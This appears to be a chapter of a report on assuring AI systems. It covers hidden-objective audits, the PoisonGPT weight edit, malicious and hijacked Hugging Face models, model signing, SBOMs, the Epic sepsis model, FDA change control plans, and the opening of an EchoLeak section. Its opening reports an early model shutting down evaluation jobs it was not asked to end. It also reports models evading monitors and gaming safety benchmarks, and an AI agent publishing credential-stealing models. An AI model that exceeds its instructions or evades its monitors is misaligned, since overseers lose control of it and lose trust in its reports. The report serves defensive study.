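Looking inside the model can also help with investigating incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how an early version of the model, when asked to end one evaluation job, shut down others as well. An investigator cannot tell from the action alone whether the model misunderstood the request or ignored it. These two causes need different fixes, and internal evidence may help to tell which one occurred. Anthropic's tools found features in that model related to concealment and strategic manipulation.

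### How much a clean reading is worth

Internal evidence is much better at confirming a problem than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, but that failing to do so "tells us little". As an invented example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without revealing it. An audit would find half of all hidden objectives and raise a false alarm on 2% of models without one. If the audit finds something, the chance that the model has a hidden objective rises to about 74%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%.

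The weak point is the detection rate, which nobody can measure for naturally occurring hidden objectives because there is no collection of models known to have them. Researchers can instead plant an objective in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams with different levels of access examine such a model.

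In an experiment of this kind the right answer is known, unlike in an ordinary audit, and comparing teams with different access helps to show what an outside auditor should ask for. But the experiment cannot provide a detection rate for a safety case. Even if four independent teams all succeeded, the result would show, with 95% confidence, only that such teams succeed on that model more than 47% of the time. An objective that arises by accident in training may also leave fainter traces than one that researchers put there, or different ones.

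Detection rates may also fall over time. The same digest that describes the text translators reports that models trained on descriptions of monitors or test designs evaded monitors and scored as safer on benchmarks. If developers train a model until a probe stops raising alarms, the training may remove the misbehaviour or merely move it to where the probe cannot detect it. They can guard against this by reserving some probes for the final check, as they would a separate test set.

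The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits. This is a reason not to use internal monitoring that finds no problem as the main support for a claim that a model is safe, though looking inside the model can still be useful. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, "the model behaved well only because it recognised the test" is a defeater for almost any claim based on behavioural tests. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests and then repeating them is one of the few direct ways to investigate this defeater. If the model then misbehaves, the developer has found a fault that the original tests missed. If it does not, the doubt shrinks by an amount that depends on how well the suppression worked.

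Internal monitors can also add a layer of protection while the model is in use, like the guards around a collision-avoidance network. They help less if they fail in the same cases as the other layers. For example, a monitor of written reasoning and a monitor of activations might both miss quick actions that the model takes with almost no reasoning, written or internal. To find out how often this happens, a developer has to run both monitors on the same known cases of misbehaviour and count the ones that neither catches.

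## An altered model under a copied name: signatures and component inventories

A buyer who cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether someone has altered it can check where the file came from. In 2023 Mithril Security, a company developing a tool for such checks, demonstrated why buyers might need them. It changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. It then published the altered model on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under the name EleuterAI, without the h.

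### One changed fact

As Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT*, the company used a published method called ROME, which rewrites a single association in a trained model. At one step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers representing the subject, k, by a matrix of weights, W. The result, Wk, carries some of what the model has learned about that subject. To change the result to v for one chosen subject, k*, a simplified version of ROME adds this matrix to W:

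(v − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

The chosen subject now gives exactly v. For any other subject k, the result changes in proportion to k*ᵀk, which is close to zero if k* and k are nearly orthogonal. The model's answers about the Eiffel Tower therefore stay much the same. The attacker does not have to retrain the model.

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people. The models' accuracy differed by 0.1%, or one answer in 1,000, so a buyer who set a pass mark would almost certainly have accepted both or rejected both. Even if a general-knowledge test happened to include a question about the moon landing, the alteration would add only one wrong answer to the model's ordinary mistakes.

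ToxiGen does not test factual knowledge, so the result is weak evidence that the edit left the model's other factual knowledge intact. But an attacker only needs the altered model to pass the tests the buyer runs.

Nobody seems to have been harmed. According to a Motherboard report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, thought it unlikely that anyone had used the model in a product. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril announced what it had done.

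### Copied and recycled names

Criminals have since used the same disguise. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a page that imitated a new OpenAI release in May 2026 and copied its description almost word for word. Users who followed the page's instructions ran a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys from Windows computers. The page reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer is almost certain the figures were inflated. Hugging Face removed the page.

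An attacker can also take over a genuine name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that fetched the model by name would then receive the attacker's version. If the organisation had transferred its models to a new owner before deleting its account, the site redirected requests to the new address and users noticed nothing, but the redirection stopped once someone else registered the old name.

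Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that relied on model names anyone could claim. It also found such names in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues. On both platforms, it showed that a model under a reclaimed name could give an attacker access to the machine that ran it. Google began daily scans for abandoned names after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a model instead of the latest, or by keeping their own checked copy.

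Malicious models appear to be rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, about one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads in total. But Hugging Face removes the malicious models it learns about, so a scan on one day undercounts them. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that two days before the scan, the site disabled 13 repositories in a case where an AI agent was publishing fake models that stole login details.

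The five models contained a hidden Windows program or an altered chat template, the text that formats a conversation for the model. PoisonGPT used neither, so a search for such additions would miss it. Safer file formats don't prevent edited weights either. Grzelak, Olive and Pande explain in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* that some model files can run code when loaded, whereas the Safetensors format stores only weights and descriptive data. Safetensors prevents that attack, but a file with edited weights is still valid because the weights are still ordinary numbers.

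### From a hash to a signature

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash. A buyer who knew the hash of the original GPT-J-6B could have detected Mithril's edit by comparing hashes, without asking the model any questions.

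However, a hash on the download page does not help if the attacker controls the page, because the attacker can post the hash of the altered file. The developer therefore adds a digital signature, which the attacker cannot forge without the developer's private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends this format. With the details from CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the process works as follows:

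1. The developer lists all the files that make up the model, such as the weights, the configuration and the code that prepares the input.
2. The developer calculates a hash for each file. Very large files can be split up so that several processors share the work.
3. The developer writes the file names and hashes into one list, called a manifest, in a fixed layout.
4. The developer signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
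5. The buyer decides whose signature to accept, and checks that this signer signed the manifest.
6. The buyer recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and accepts the model only if they all match.

Signing one manifest is safer than signing each file separately. Suppose a new version of the speed-sign reader takes pixel values from 0 to 1, while the old one took 0 to 255. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the new weights with the old image-processing code, and every signature would be valid even though nobody had tested the two together.

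CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication. Buyers should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. If an engineer compresses the model to fit a car's chip, the new file has a different hash, so the engineer has to sign it too and record which model it came from.

Anyone who steals a private key can sign files in its owner's name. Sigstore, a set of signing tools that OMS supports, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signature also goes into a log, which a company can check for releases it did not authorise. OMS also works with ordinary company certificates. NVIDIA has signed every model it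 publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the named identity signed the manifest, and that the files it lists have not changed since. Signatures can therefore be used to check that the model in the driver's sign reader is the one the manufacturer tested. The testers can sign a statement containing the model's score and hash, and the car can recalculate the hash when it starts. But the signature does not show that the model is safe, that its training data was clean or that the signer is honest.

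A signature does not by itself solve the problem of a copied name. Google (2023) argued that signatures make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the altered model either fails the check or can be traced to its publisher. That works for a buyer who insists on EleutherAI's signature. But the owner of the misspelled "EleuterAI" page could have legitimately signed the altered model under that name, and a buyer who copied the expected name from the page would have seen a valid signature. The buyer has to get the name from a source the attacker does not control, such as a contract.

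CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a sharing site altering a model is true only if buyers check the signature, and only for files on the manifest. An attacker could leave the signed files unchanged and add a malicious program alongside them, so buyers should also reject any file not on the manifest.

### A signed record of training

To find out how a developer made a model, a buyer needs a different kind of signed statement, a training attestation. In CoSAI's general form, identity A states that process P turned inputs I into model X. Google proposed using SLSA, an existing specification for recording how software was built, because training also turns inputs into an output. For the sign reader, the record might contain:

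- the version and hash of the training program
- the hash of the model that training started from
- the hash of the set of training photographs
- the training settings
- the hash of the finished weights
- the signature of the computing platform that ran the training

The platform produces and signs the record so that an engineer on the project cannot easily falsify it. The record would reveal an insider's edit to the weights after training but before release, because the released file would no longer match the hash of the finished weights. The developer's own signature would not reveal the edit if the developer had unknowingly signed the edited file.

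The record proves that the platform reported these inputs and this output. The buyer still has to trust the platform, because repeating the training to check the report is impractical. Huynh and Hardouin write that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that retraining a large model often costs too much.

The record also identifies the training data, but it doesn't show that the data was clean. A dataset with 250 poisoned documents can be hashed like any other. If someone later discovers the poisoning, developers can use the record to look up every model trained on that dataset.

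Training records are less widely adopted than signatures. In 2023, Google's tools for them were experimental and limited to smaller models, and the ready-made platforms suited only training that didn't need specialised AI chips. Two years later, CoSAI still described signed training records as a future feature of OpenSSF's software. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes extending the chain of signatures from the training data to each answer the model gives.

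### An inventory for one component

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the parts in software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list of what an SBOM for an AI system should include. It has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the inventory itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

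Developers usually write these inventories in one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. Both can list a model and its training data as separate items and record the connection between them. The draft guide *Minimum Elements* shows that CycloneDX gives a model the type "machine-learning-model" and a dataset the type "data". Older versions of the formats are less suitable. The SBOM guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2025) sets CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 as the minimum versions.

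The table shows part of an inventory for the sign reader, using some of the G7 elements. The entries are invented, and the last column shows how a carmaker could check each one.

| Element | Entry | How the carmaker can check it |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author and signature | The supplier's name, with its signature | Verify the signature |
| System components | Image-cropping code 1.8, sign model 2.3, output code 1.4 | Compare with the installed files |
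| Model hash | SHA-256, beginning 7c1e | Recalculate it |
| Model description | Retrained from an open image classifier; few training images of signs in snow | Ask for a signed training record, and test the model on snowy signs |
| Dataset provenance | 400,000 photographs from the supplier's own cars, labelled by a contractor | Inspect the photographs, or rely on an auditor |
| Dataset hash | SHA-256, beginning e05a | Recalculate it, but only with a copy of the data |
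| Infrastructure software | Image library 4.2, model runtime 1.19 | Search lists of known vulnerabilities |
| Vulnerability referencing | Link to the supplier's security notices | Follow the notices |

A signed inventory proves who compiled the list and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the entries are true, and Sharif criticises both formats for recording a model's history without any cryptographic check. It also cannot prove that the list is complete, because a reader cannot tell whether the author left out a library. Under the G7 guidance, authors should also write "unknown" if they lack a version number or cannot obtain the file needed to calculate a hash, and a carmaker should look for those entries first.

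Inventories are most useful when something goes wrong. If a researcher reports a flaw in image library 4.2, a carmaker with an inventory for every component can find the affected cars by searching those inventories instead of writing to hundreds of suppliers. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an SBOM is not enough by itself and that organisations must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

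The next table compares what each kind of evidence would reveal about four problems with the sign reader, assuming the carmaker checks the evidence properly.

| Problem | Developer's signature | Training record | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits the weights after release | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it if the model's hash is listed |
| An insider edits the weights between training and signing | No | Reveals it | No, if it lists the edited file's hash |
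| The training data is poisoned | No | No, but it identifies the dataset | No, but it helps to find affected models later |
| A library has a known vulnerability | No | Only if it lists the library | Reveals it if the library is listed |

The G7 elements are voluntary, although some countries may require certain elements by law. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its international partners published a more general list, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces an American list from 2021. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the new list applies to all software, including AI.

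Agencies from eight countries have also issued joint guidance on AI supply chains, which Australia's lead agency, ASD's ACSC (2025), first published in October 2025. It describes risks that buyers should raise with their suppliers and lets each organisation choose protective measures based on its own risk assessment. But a supplier may be unable to answer a buyer's questions.

### When the supplier cannot show the evidence

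The UK Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Problem Book* (2025) is a public list of security problems that the ministry wants researchers and companies to help solve. It explains that export restrictions may prevent a supplier from being open about its technology, and that the evidence may contain trade secrets. Pressing for more disclosure could drive suppliers away from defence work and weaken the country's industrial base. The document covers military equipment in general, but a supplier of a learned component may also want to keep its training data secret.

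The ministry may also be unable to share its threat assessments or some security requirements with suppliers, because this information could help an adversary. A supplier could therefore collect a great deal of evidence about the wrong threats.

A third-party auditor whom both sides trust could inspect the data and design in confidence, then sign a statement that includes the model's hash. The hash lets the ministry check that the statement refers to the model it received. The signature proves only that the auditor made the statement, so the ministry also needs to know what the auditor examined. "We found no backdoor" means little if the auditor checked only the labels on the photographs. If the ministry can share its threat assessment with the auditor, the audit can cover threats the supplier does not know about.

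Cryptography can reduce how much the supplier has to reveal. For example, the sign reader's supplier could hash each of its 400,000 photographs, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single root hash is left. It would give the buyer this root hash before the buyer picks 300 photographs at random. The supplier would then reveal only those photographs, each with the 19 or so hashes that connect it to the root. It could not substitute better photographs, because they would not produce the same root hash.

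If all 300 labels are right, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels in the whole set are wrong. This is useful evidence about ordinary labelling mistakes but gives little protection against sabotage. If an attacker had planted 250 doctored photographs, the sample would have only a 17% chance of including one, and the buyer might not recognise it.

The buyer also has to know that the supplier trained the model on those photographs. The computationally intensive cryptographic proof that can protect a buyer against backdoors can also show that a particular training program, run on the photographs used to compute the root hash, produced the weights in the delivered file. A zero-knowledge proof shows this without revealing the photographs.

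Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative. A protected processor runs the training and signs a statement of which program and data it used, but the buyer must trust the processor's manufacturer. When Mithril published PoisonGPT, it was developing AICert, an open-source tool to link models to their data and training code with cryptographic proof.

All these methods prove facts about files and calculations, but not that the supplier's own cars took the photographs or that a sign labelled 30 really was a 30. Someone has to vouch for that, preferably when the supplier collects the data. If export rules keep the ministry's staff away from the data, that person may have to be an auditor approved by the supplier's government, and the ministry would have to decide how far to trust that auditor.

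## A sepsis predictor and the medical rules for changing models after release

A signature can show that a hospital received the same model its developer tested, but not that the model works on the hospital's own patients. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example of this problem. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems. The company's model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the record every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert if the score reaches a limit the hospital has set.

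Epic developed the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it adequately.

### What Michigan found

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test on patients whose data were not used to develop it. They examined the model's scores for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

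Their main measure was AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used to rate backdoor probes. Here it is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

With the alert threshold set at 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model gave alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those stays, or 12%, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

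An alert helps most when clinicians have not yet acted. Healthcare Innovation reports how many patients received antibiotics in time, which allows a breakdown of the 2,552 cases:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in time | 660 | about 1,000 |
| No antibiotics in time | 183 | about 700 |

The model flagged only about one in five of the patients in the bottom row, who had the most to gain from an alert. If staff had reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have made 109 assessments for each case they found.

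### Why the two figures differ

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

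The first version also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is good evidence of infection, but only because a clinician already suspects one. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study, of 77,000 adults at the university's hospital, that measured how much such clues could matter.

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
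| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 53% |

All three rows describe the same model at the same hospital. The 87% figure is correct, but it includes predictions made too late to help. Before the blood culture, the model did little better than guessing.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model for the hospital. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

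The choice of limit does not explain the low AUC, because AUC takes every possible limit into account. A higher limit would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The objection about tuning is stronger, but it also implies that a hospital cannot rely on the developer's figure until it has tuned and tested the model itself. Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths are a more important measure than AUC, but an association alone does not show that the alerts caused the reduction.

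### Dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to develop or test a model and the data it receives in use. The patients may be older or sicker, laboratories may return results at different times, or clinicians may define the disease differently. Dataset shift can also occur while a model stays at the same hospital, for example when the hospital changes its blood tests.

The simplest kind of shift is a change in how common the disease is. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. The table applies these rates to 10,000 patients at two hospitals.

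| | Sepsis in 7.1% of patients | Sepsis in 2.2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 710 | 220 |
| Correct alarms | 426 | 132 |
| False alarms | 929 | 978 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 31% | 12% |

The alarm separates the two groups of patients equally well in both hospitals. But at the second hospital, seven out of eight alarms would be false, and nurses might start ignoring them. A check for unfamiliar inputs, like the one in the SMIRK pedestrian brake, would not detect this shift because each patient looks ordinary.

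In practice, other things change along with the frequency of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The first version of the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. In a hospital with more sepsis, the higher frequency could therefore raise the share of alarms that are correct while the model's worse performance lowers it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 47% to 83% across several external studies.

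Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it locally. They compared the health systems using the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases at each.

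| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Alert limit | AUC | False-alarm rate | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 92% | 4% | 20% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 90% | 6% | 25% |
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 82% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 85% | 12% | 26% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Results still varied widely between sites. MetroHealth had the lowest false-alarm rate, but sepsis was less than a third as common there as in Oregon, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's limit of 37.

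The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model is unreliable in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%.

A larger test at one hospital would not solve this problem. Testing on a million more patients at MetroHealth would have made the 92% more precise but would not have predicted Michigan's 82%. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each health system to validate the model locally. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

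### A plan for changing the model

A developer who finds a dataset shift will often want to retrain the model. In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specific changes in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. The plan is optional and has three parts:

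- **Description of modifications:** each change the manufacturer intends to make, and how the changed device should perform.
- **Modification protocol:** the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the performance limits it must meet.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol reduces the risks.

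In a webinar on the previous edition, FDA officials explained how a manufacturer should use an authorised plan. The manufacturer first checks whether the plan's description includes the change, then whether it has followed the protocol's methods and met the protocol's performance limits. If both are true, it can release the change without a new application, but must record its analysis. Otherwise it has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, which will usually require a new application.

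A manufacturer generally also needs a new review to change the plan itself, so it cannot relax a limit after a disappointing result. It also cannot use the plan as a general licence to change the device. In a draft covering all kinds of device, quoted by King & Spalding, the FDA recommends that a plan include "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

### One retraining passes and another fails

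Suppose the FDA has authorised a sepsis alarm for adults at four hospitals. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it once a year on data from recent patients, keeping the same inputs and type of model. The protocol requires a test on 20,000 new patients, 1,000 of them with sepsis, and counts a case as caught only if the alarm comes before a clinician orders a culture or antibiotics. The impact assessment identifies the risk that retraining could improve average performance but make the alarm worse at one hospital, so the protocol also sets a minimum performance for each hospital.

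| Measure | Limit | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases caught overall | At least 60%, with 95% confidence | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) |
| False-alarm rate | At most 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Cases caught at Hospital A | At least 55% | 264 of 400 (66%) | 288 of 400 (72%) |
| Cases caught at Hospital B | At least 55% | 198 of 300 (66%) | 213 of 300 (71%) |
| Cases caught at Hospital C | At least 55% | 128 of 200 (64%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |
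| Cases caught at Hospital D | At least 55% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 47 of 100 (47%) |

The first retrained model passes. Its overall detection rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so even the low end is above 60%. The manufacturer can release it, record the results and continue monitoring.

After the second retraining, the model performs better on average and raises fewer false alarms, but it fails at Hospital D, so the manufacturer must stop the release. Perhaps that hospital has changed laboratories and now gets an important blood result several hours later. The existing version stays in use while the manufacturer investigates, and any further attempt must be tested on new patients.

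The plan covers only adults, so a version for children would need a new review however well it performed. Adding nurses' written notes as an input would also fall outside the plan.

The first retrained model's pass at Hospital D is weak evidence, since 60 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 50%. The plan's value also depends on what the protocol measures. If it used AUC over the whole hospital stay, a retrained model could pass by relying more on antibiotic orders, even if its early warnings got worse. The FDA's review of the protocol is therefore at least as important as the test results that follow.

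### The lifecycle guidance is still a draft

In January 2025, the FDA also published a 67-page draft of broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft covers risks, data, user interfaces, and the documents a manufacturer should submit.

The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that the agency had moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027 and aims to finish it within 12 months of October 2026. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, having published a discussion paper in August 2026 that asked for views on subjects including monitoring after release.

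### What recalls reveal

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a test on new patients. Recalls give some indication of what goes wrong after release, although a recall can mean that a device was corrected, not only that it was withdrawn.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in all, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

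In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

It is unclear whether clinical studies prevent recalls. Lee and colleagues found that a lack of validation nearly tripled the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. But when Ren and colleagues adjusted for a wider range of characteristics, missing information about a study raised the estimated risk by only 39%, and the range of uncertainty included no increase. Hardware probably complicates the comparison, because manufacturers recalled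 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of software sold alone.

Recalls also reflect only problems that someone noticed and acted on. Software that runs as its developer intended but misses two-thirds of cases may never be recalled. A low rate of recalls is therefore poor evidence that a group of devices works well.

### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised trial can measure whether using a model changes what happens to patients, while a validation study measures whether the model's outputs are correct. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI software routed each mammogram to one or two radiologists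 and helped them find cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. They may have been missed at the last mammogram or have grown since.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

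The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and it did. The results do not establish the 12% reduction in later diagnoses that ecancer reported. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the true effect could plausibly range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. There is stronger evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening. Earlier results also showed that it cut their reading work by 44%.

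Randomisation matters because the two groups differed only by chance before screening began. A hospital that introduces a sepsis alarm may also hire more nurses or retrain its doctors, so a fall in deaths could have several causes. The mammography trial also tested the radiologists and the software together, including any tendency to trust the software too much. Interval cancers were diagnosed outside the screening round, so the software's output had little influence on whether doctors eventually found them.

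But the result applies to a particular use. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. The trial began recruiting in April 2021, and the full results appeared in January 2026. A manufacturer that retrained its model every year would have made several new versions in that time. It could use a change control plan to show that a new version is as accurate as the one in the trial, but someone would still have to argue that equal accuracy leads to equal benefit. The trial also provides weaker evidence for countries where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

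Few devices have evidence of this kind. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 devices to registered trials, and three to trials whose main outcome was patients' health. The shortage is clear, although they probably missed some trials because they found registrations through links on the FDA's pages.

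### Harm before detection

The main objection to relying on monitoring after release is that it detects harm only after it has reached patients. Suppose a sepsis alarm normally catches 60% of cases, and a change at the laboratory reduces this to 45%. A hospital with 100 cases a month expects the alarm to catch 60, and investigates any month in which it catches 50 or fewer. Before the change, chance alone would produce a count that low about once in three years. After the change, it would happen in about 87% of months, so the hospital would probably notice after one month and 15 extra missed cases.

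A hospital with ten cases a month has to wait for much stronger evidence, because its detection rate varies more from month to month. If it investigates when it catches two or fewer in a month, it will take ten months on average to notice the same problem, and by then it will also have missed about 15 extra cases. Combining the figures from ten such hospitals would speed up detection if all of them had the problem. If only one did, the combined number of cases caught would fall by 1.5 a month, too little to notice.

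These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the hospital eventually identifies every case. In their study, Wong and colleagues could count only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they missed any patient whose sepsis nobody treated. Alerts can also prompt those orders, which may make the model look more accurate than it is.

A hospital can get an earlier warning by tracking how many blood results are missing or how many alerts it gets each day, because neither requires waiting for diagnoses. It can also run a new version silently, comparing its scores with patients' outcomes before showing staff any alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

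The objection is a good reason not to replace testing before release with monitoring. Several months of silent local testing might have revealed the first Epic model's weaknesses without exposing patients to its alerts. But refusing to change a model does not remove the risk, because patients and hospital practices still change. A trial cannot remove the risk either, because its participants are also patients and its results may take years.

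How much harm is acceptable before a failure is detected depends partly on what happens when the model fails. In the 2021 study, clinicians still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed. That protection would weaken if staff began to take no alert as a sign that a patient was safe.

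## A data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: managing AI vulnerabilities over a lifetime

A sepsis alarm can get worse after release without anyone intending it, but other weaknesses are found because somebody looks for them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that they could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a worker one email, without the worker clicking on anything. Copilot is an office assistant that uses a language model to answer a worker's questions using their emails, files and chats.

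Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes what happened next. The exact date in April comes from the flaw's public record, republished by GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs builds a working demonstration and reports it to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft makes its first repairs and, on 9 April, reserves the identifier CVE-2025-32711 |
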